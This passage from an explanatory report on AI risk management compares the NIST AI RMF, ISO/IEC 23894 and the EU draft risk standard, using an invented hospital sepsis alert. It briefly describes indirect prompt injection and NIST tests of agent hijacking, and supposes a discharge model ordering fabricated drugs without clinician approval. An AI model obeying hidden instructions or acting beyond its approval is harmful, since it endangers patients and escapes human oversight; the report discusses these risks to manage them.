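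The 2020 Act requires the framework to provide common definitions of fairness and bias, among other things, so NIST could delete the framework's references to DEI but could not easily drop bias as a subject. The Act's list does not include misinformation or climate change.

It makes sense for the hospital to write the risks it cares about into its own policy. For example, it can test whether the model invents more facts about patients whose notes came through an interpreter, whatever the next version includes.

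### Which version is current

As of early December 2026, version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, is still current. In a presentation on 27 March, NIST (2026) listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" as future work. In June, its framework page said that version 1.0 "is being revised". NIST has published no revised text since.

Some commercial websites give the impression that a revised framework has already been published. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) is named after a version that does not exist, as the article acknowledges a few lines later. I.S. Partners, a compliance firm, offers a 2026 "roadmap" for the framework's "latest version" that starts with an inventory it calls an AI bill of materials. Such advice may be useful, but a buyer who puts "NIST AI RMF 1.1" into a contract is asking the vendor to follow a nonexistent document. It is safer to cite NIST AI 100-1 and its date.

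A different document does have a version 1.1, which may add to the confusion. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025) is the UC Berkeley researchers' profile for general-purpose models. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, a notice from the University of California research institute CITRIS, describes version 1.1 as the profile's first annual update.

Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is also replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications, though it still calls the framework the AI RMF.

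### Systems that act on their own

The Profile offers little guidance on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and operate other software without a person approving each step. NIST mentions "autonomous agents" once in the actions, in a list of security threats under MS-2.7-001. Other parts of the Profile do help, including its description of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, and GV-1.7-001, which calls for the ability to deactivate a system. But no action covers which tools an agent may use or which steps need a person's approval.

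The hospital would notice the gap if it let its model order the medicines named in a discharge summary. At present, a fabricated drug appears only in a draft, and a clinician has a good chance of deleting it. If the model ordered the drug while writing the draft, the pharmacy might dispense it before anyone read the summary. The danger would be much greater even if the fabrication rate stayed at 2%.

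NIST's newer work on agents is mostly about security. By March 2026, it had received about 400 responses to a request for information on securing agents and had listed guidelines on the subject as upcoming. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also built a mock office software suite to test how easily attackers can hijack an agent. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft, covers protecting AI systems, defending against AI-enabled attacks and using AI in cyber defence. It adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI RMF.

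NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced in November 2026, describes a meeting of more than 400 people on how to handle incidents, including those that involve no attacker and arise from a system's "unintended actions". Future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The hospital would need to know these if its model ordered the wrong drug, but the report gives attendees' views and is not a profile with actions to follow.

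NIST has also started on a profile for critical infrastructure, which the US government defines as including healthcare. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page outline dated 7 April, proposes guidance that would help operators choose risk management practices and tell suppliers what they require. Its examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails, and robots with fail-safe controllers. It emphasises predictable behaviour and systems that fail gradually and alert a human supervisor. For now, the note mainly invites people to contribute.

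Berkeley researchers have moved faster: Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues published a 67-page profile for agentic AI in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). They argue that risk management centred on the model is inadequate for agents, which can make decisions independently and set their own intermediate goals. The medicine orders illustrate why, because the same model is far more dangerous when it has access to the pharmacy system. Their earlier profile for general-purpose models is mainly useful to the companies that build them, whereas a hospital that deploys an agent has to decide for itself what the agent may do.

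The two Berkeley profiles lack NIST's authority, but like NIST's profiles they are voluntary, so the hospital can use them side by side. Whichever it uses, a cautious rule would let the discharge model propose a prescription but require a clinician to approve the order before it reaches the pharmacy.

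## Choosing between the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894, and judging the result

The hospital could have managed both of its AI systems with ISO/IEC 23894, which NIST's 2019 plan had listed as a new proposal. ISO and IEC published the standard in February 2023, within weeks of the AI RMF. Both documents are voluntary and let an organisation set its own limits, so the choice depends mostly on how the organisation already manages risk. They differ more in whose losses count as a risk, and EU law is stricter on this than either document.

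### How ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000

ISO 31000 gives general guidance on managing risks of any kind. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts it to AI. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000, refers readers to that standard under each heading, and adds advice on AI only where ISO and IEC saw a need. Under "Integration", for example, it adds nothing. An organisation using ISO/IEC 23894 therefore needs ISO 31000 as well.

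ISO/IEC 23894 has three main parts. Clause 4 covers the eight principles of ISO 31000. It adds no guidance on the principles that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised, but it does on the other five. On using the best available information, it warns that historical data may be scarce for a new technology and advises developers to track the further uses people find for a system. On involving stakeholders, it suggests asking affected people where a system needs human oversight and what would count as bias.

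Clause 5 covers the "framework", ISO's term for the arrangements that make risk management part of an organisation's ordinary work. The governing body sets the overall risk appetite, and managers identify, assess and treat individual risks.

Clause 6 describes the risk management process. An organisation defines its risk criteria, identifies what could go wrong and which controls already exist, and estimates the consequences and their likelihood. It then compares the estimate with its criteria, treats the risk, monitors the result and keeps a record. A team that has worked through NIST's four functions would recognise every step. Three annexes list common AI objectives and sources of risk, and give an example of how the process fits the life cycle of an AI system.

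ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so an organisation cannot obtain a certificate for following it. Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI work. RSI Security's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework to ISO-IEC-42001 Crosswalk* recommends the AI RMF as preparation for that certificate. RSI Security sells compliance advice, but a mapping that Microsoft submitted to NIST also shows overlap between the two documents. It links GOVERN 1.3, on how much risk management a system needs, to the clauses of 42001 on assessing and treating AI risk.

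A certificate covers the management system, not each product. The hospital could hold one and still run an alert that misses 300 sepsis cases, as long as it followed its own procedures when it accepted that number.

### What the crosswalk shows

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document to the parts of another. NIST released a draft, *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), on the same day as the AI RMF, when the ISO text was still a final draft. In August 2025, INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, replaced it with *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025). NIST includes the new version in its online list, *Crosswalk Documents*, but notes there that a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

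| AI RMF function | Main matching parts of ISO/IEC 23894 | In the sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership, integration, design and evaluation of the framework | The board makes the chief medical officer responsible |
| Map | Context, scope and risk criteria; identifying assets, risk sources, events and consequences | The team records the alert's purpose and the limit of 200 misses |
| Measure | Existing controls, likelihood, consequences, risk evaluation and monitoring | Testers find 300 misses and compare them with the limit |
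| Manage | Implementation, risk treatment, monitoring and recording | The vendor lowers the threshold and the hospital tracks the results |

In 2023 NIST left out ISO's "risk evaluation", an important step in which an organisation compares a risk with its criteria. In the revision, INCITS placed it under Measure, where MEASURE 2.6 already calls for the same comparison.

The match is still loose because INCITS matched ISO clauses to whole functions, not to the 72 subcategories, so a user can't tell which of NIST's outcomes lack an ISO counterpart. Some clauses also appear more than once, such as recording and reporting, which comes under three of the four functions.

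Clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, is the only ISO clause that INCITS lists as having no counterpart in the AI RMF. Even this gap is doubtful, because INCITS matched a closely related clause, on establishing communication and consultation, to the AI RMF's Govern function, and MEASURE 1.3 provides for consulting affected communities.

Since the content is so similar, practical matters should decide. NIST's documents are free, and the Playbook suggests actions for every subcategory, which helps a hospital that is starting from nothing. A manufacturer or insurer that already organises its risk work around ISO 31000 will probably find 23894 easier, because the AI advice fits under headings its staff know. A company that has an ISO-based risk register but needs more detail on testing individual systems can sensibly use both, taking that detail from NIST's Measure function. It should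 keep one file per system, because with two the same alert could end up with two different tolerances.

### Risk to whom?

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 9 requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO and IEC acknowledge in a note to 23894 that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion.

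The sepsis alert shows how the definitions can lead to different answers. With the lower threshold it misses 160 of 2,000 cases, which meets the hospital's objective of no more than 200. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 patients speak little English, and the alert misses 40 of them. That is 20% of the group, compared with under 7% of everyone else. A hospital that looks only at its objective would conclude that it had succeeded, but if it asks whom the system could harm, it would find a group of patients with three times the usual risk of a missed diagnosis, and possibly a case of discrimination.

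The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) considers this difference fundamental. Its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, written soon after the Act entered into force in August 2024, found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. The brief also called for standards that focus more on the product than on the organisation and that require providers to show through testing that their safeguards work. A year earlier, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) had found that the international standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that planned European standards would address many of the gaps.

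The JRC is right about the definition, but a careful organisation can use 23894 to protect people. ISO/IEC advise organisations to identify how AI affects fairness, privacy, safety and human rights, among other things. A hospital can make equal care one of its objectives, but this protection depends on which objectives it chooses. NIST is somewhere in between, because its definition of risk also allows for good outcomes but it focuses mostly on harm. MEASURE 2.11 would lead the hospital to compare the two groups of patients.

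### The European risk standard

If a company follows a harmonised standard, the AI Act presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as a European standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), but it contains only guidance, and the JRC points out that such a document cannot support a presumption of conformity.

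CEN and CENELEC therefore had to write a new standard. The proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, was to compare 23894 and 42001 with Article 9 and fill the gaps. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the responsible committee declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context".

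The resulting draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228. It uses the harm-based definition and explicitly excludes managing risks faced by organisations. It addresses providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, so in the sepsis example the vendor would do most of the work, not the hospital. The vendor would have to write a risk management plan, keep a risk management file, plan and report its tests, and evaluate each remaining risk and the overall residual risk.

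But the draft does not set an acceptable level of risk. Providers must set "objective criteria" for acceptability and choose the levels themselves. Anyone who objects to the AI RMF's lack of thresholds will have the same objection to the draft. It does improve on the AI RMF in that a provider relying on the standard would have to establish its criteria through a specified process, and an annex discusses how to do so for interference with fundamental rights.

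The draft entered the formal comment stage, called the enquiry, on 7 May 2026. In Germany the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. To save time, the two bodies decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the usual final vote after a positive enquiry. Under that decision, explained in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version. The first edition could therefore go into use with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

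European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. If the risk standard appears on schedule, providers covered by the earlier date will have about eight months to adapt to it.

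### How voluntary guidance gains legal weight

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that no federal law had created broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI. But a state can still give companies an advantage in court for following NIST's framework.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 protects a defendant who discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 originally offered a similar defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Colorado postponed that Act in 2025 and changed it in 2026, so a company would need to check the current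 text before relying on the 2024 defence.

A defence of this kind gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. It also requires deciding what counts as complying with a document of 212 suggested actions when NIST does not expect anyone to carry out all of them, a question NIST never had to answer. A court would probably have to look at which actions the company chose, why it left out the others, and whether it made those choices before or after the violation.

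Two bills in Congress, from 2023 and 2024, would have made the framework binding on federal agencies by having the White House budget office direct them to adopt it, according to *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024) by the think tank R Street. Suppliers would have had to attest that they complied and give agencies enough access to data and models for testing. R Street supported the idea but noted that the bills did not specify which actions would count as consistent with the framework, or how they would be enforced. It criticised the exemption for national security systems and warned that small vendors might not be able to afford compliance. It also argued that a statute would be safer than President Biden's executive order, because a later president could rescind the order, as President Trump did. The bills expired with that Congress.

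Representatives Lieu, Nunn and Beyer introduced a successor, H.R. 8819, on 14 May 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026) records its referral to the House science committee, and it has not become law. A draft dated 3 March takes a different approach from the earlier bill, directing NIST to write federal standards that set "minimum requirements", are consistent with the AI RMF and are suitable for conformity assessment. NIST would send the standards that were ready to the Secretary of Commerce, who could make them mandatory for agencies. National security systems would remain exempt.

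Minimum requirements would partly address R Street's complaint that nobody knew what compliance meant. They would also be new for NIST, which has so far avoided telling organisations how much risk is acceptable.

Federal bank examiners now have AI guidance organised under six headings (purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance) instead of NIST's four functions. The guidance treats AI as changing a bank's existing credit, compliance and operational risks, and it does not require a separate risk appetite for AI. A bank can still organise its work around the AI RMF, but it will have to present the results in the examiners' terms.

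### Evidence of use and evidence of effect

Laws like these are based on the assumption that following the framework makes AI safer, but there is better evidence that people use the framework than that it has this effect. According to NIST, public bodies in Singapore and Japan, a Korean standards association and the software trade group BSA have all mapped their own AI guidance to NIST's. R Street reported that Microsoft, Okta, Workday and Hugging Face endorsed the earlier Senate bill. These examples show that the framework has become a common point of reference, but not how many organisations apply it to a working system, and an endorsement takes a company little effort.

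A survey could measure adoption, but a percentage means little unless readers know who answered and what counted as adoption. One hospital might report adoption because a manager has read the AI RMF, and another because it has tested every clinical system against a written risk tolerance.

Showing that the framework reduces harm is harder. In the invented example, missed sepsis cases fell from 300 to 160 after the hospital applied it. The direct cause was the lower threshold, which a cautious hospital might have chosen without any framework. To isolate the framework's effect, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals that adopted it at different times, counting missed cases and deaths the same way in each. They could not rely on each hospital's own incident reports, because a hospital that starts checking the records of patients the alert did not flag will find more missed cases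 than before, even if its safety has not worsened.

Such studies are feasible, since hospitals already count sepsis deaths. Until researchers carry them out, the case for the framework rests mainly on the argument that an organisation is more likely to control a risk it has identified, measured and assigned to someone. This is plausible, but a buyer or a court can't know whether a particular organisation has done the work well unless someone examines its records.

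### The records an assessor should ask for

An assessor can use the same list whether the organisation followed NIST, ISO/IEC 23894 or both.

| Record | What it would show | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems, with the purpose and owner of each | Whether the organisation knows what it runs and who is responsible | Staff use a system that is not on the list |
| Risk tolerance, with date and signature | Who accepted how much risk, and on whose behalf | The date is later than the test results |
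| Notes of consultation with staff and affected people | Whether anyone outside management influenced the limits | No comment ever led to a change |
| Test plan and full results, broken down by group | Whether the organisation measured the harm it was worried about | The file has only an average or a vendor's demonstration |
| Names and roles of the testers | Whether they were independent of the people who built or bought the system | The project manager signed the test report |
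| Deployment decision, with residual risks | Why the organisation went ahead and what it knew at the time | The decision does not mention the test |
| Monitoring logs and incident reports | Whether performance held up in real use | There are no incidents, and nobody was looking for any |
| Systems rejected, delayed or switched off | Whether the process can lead to a "no" | Every system passed at the first attempt |

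The dated tolerance and the full test results matter most, because with both the assessor can repeat the organisation's decision. Organisations are least likely to have the list of rejected systems ready. A hospital with two AI systems may reasonably have nothing to list, but a bank that has approved 80 systems and refused none should be able to explain why.

Well-kept documents can still be wrong, so the assessor should also follow one real case through them, such as a hospital patient whose sepsis the alert missed last month. The assessor would check whether monitoring picked up the case, whether it went into the yearly count, and whether the chief medical officer heard about it. At 160 misses a year, there should be about 13 such patients every month. If the hospital can't find one, it has either been very lucky or has stopped checking the patients the alert did not flag.
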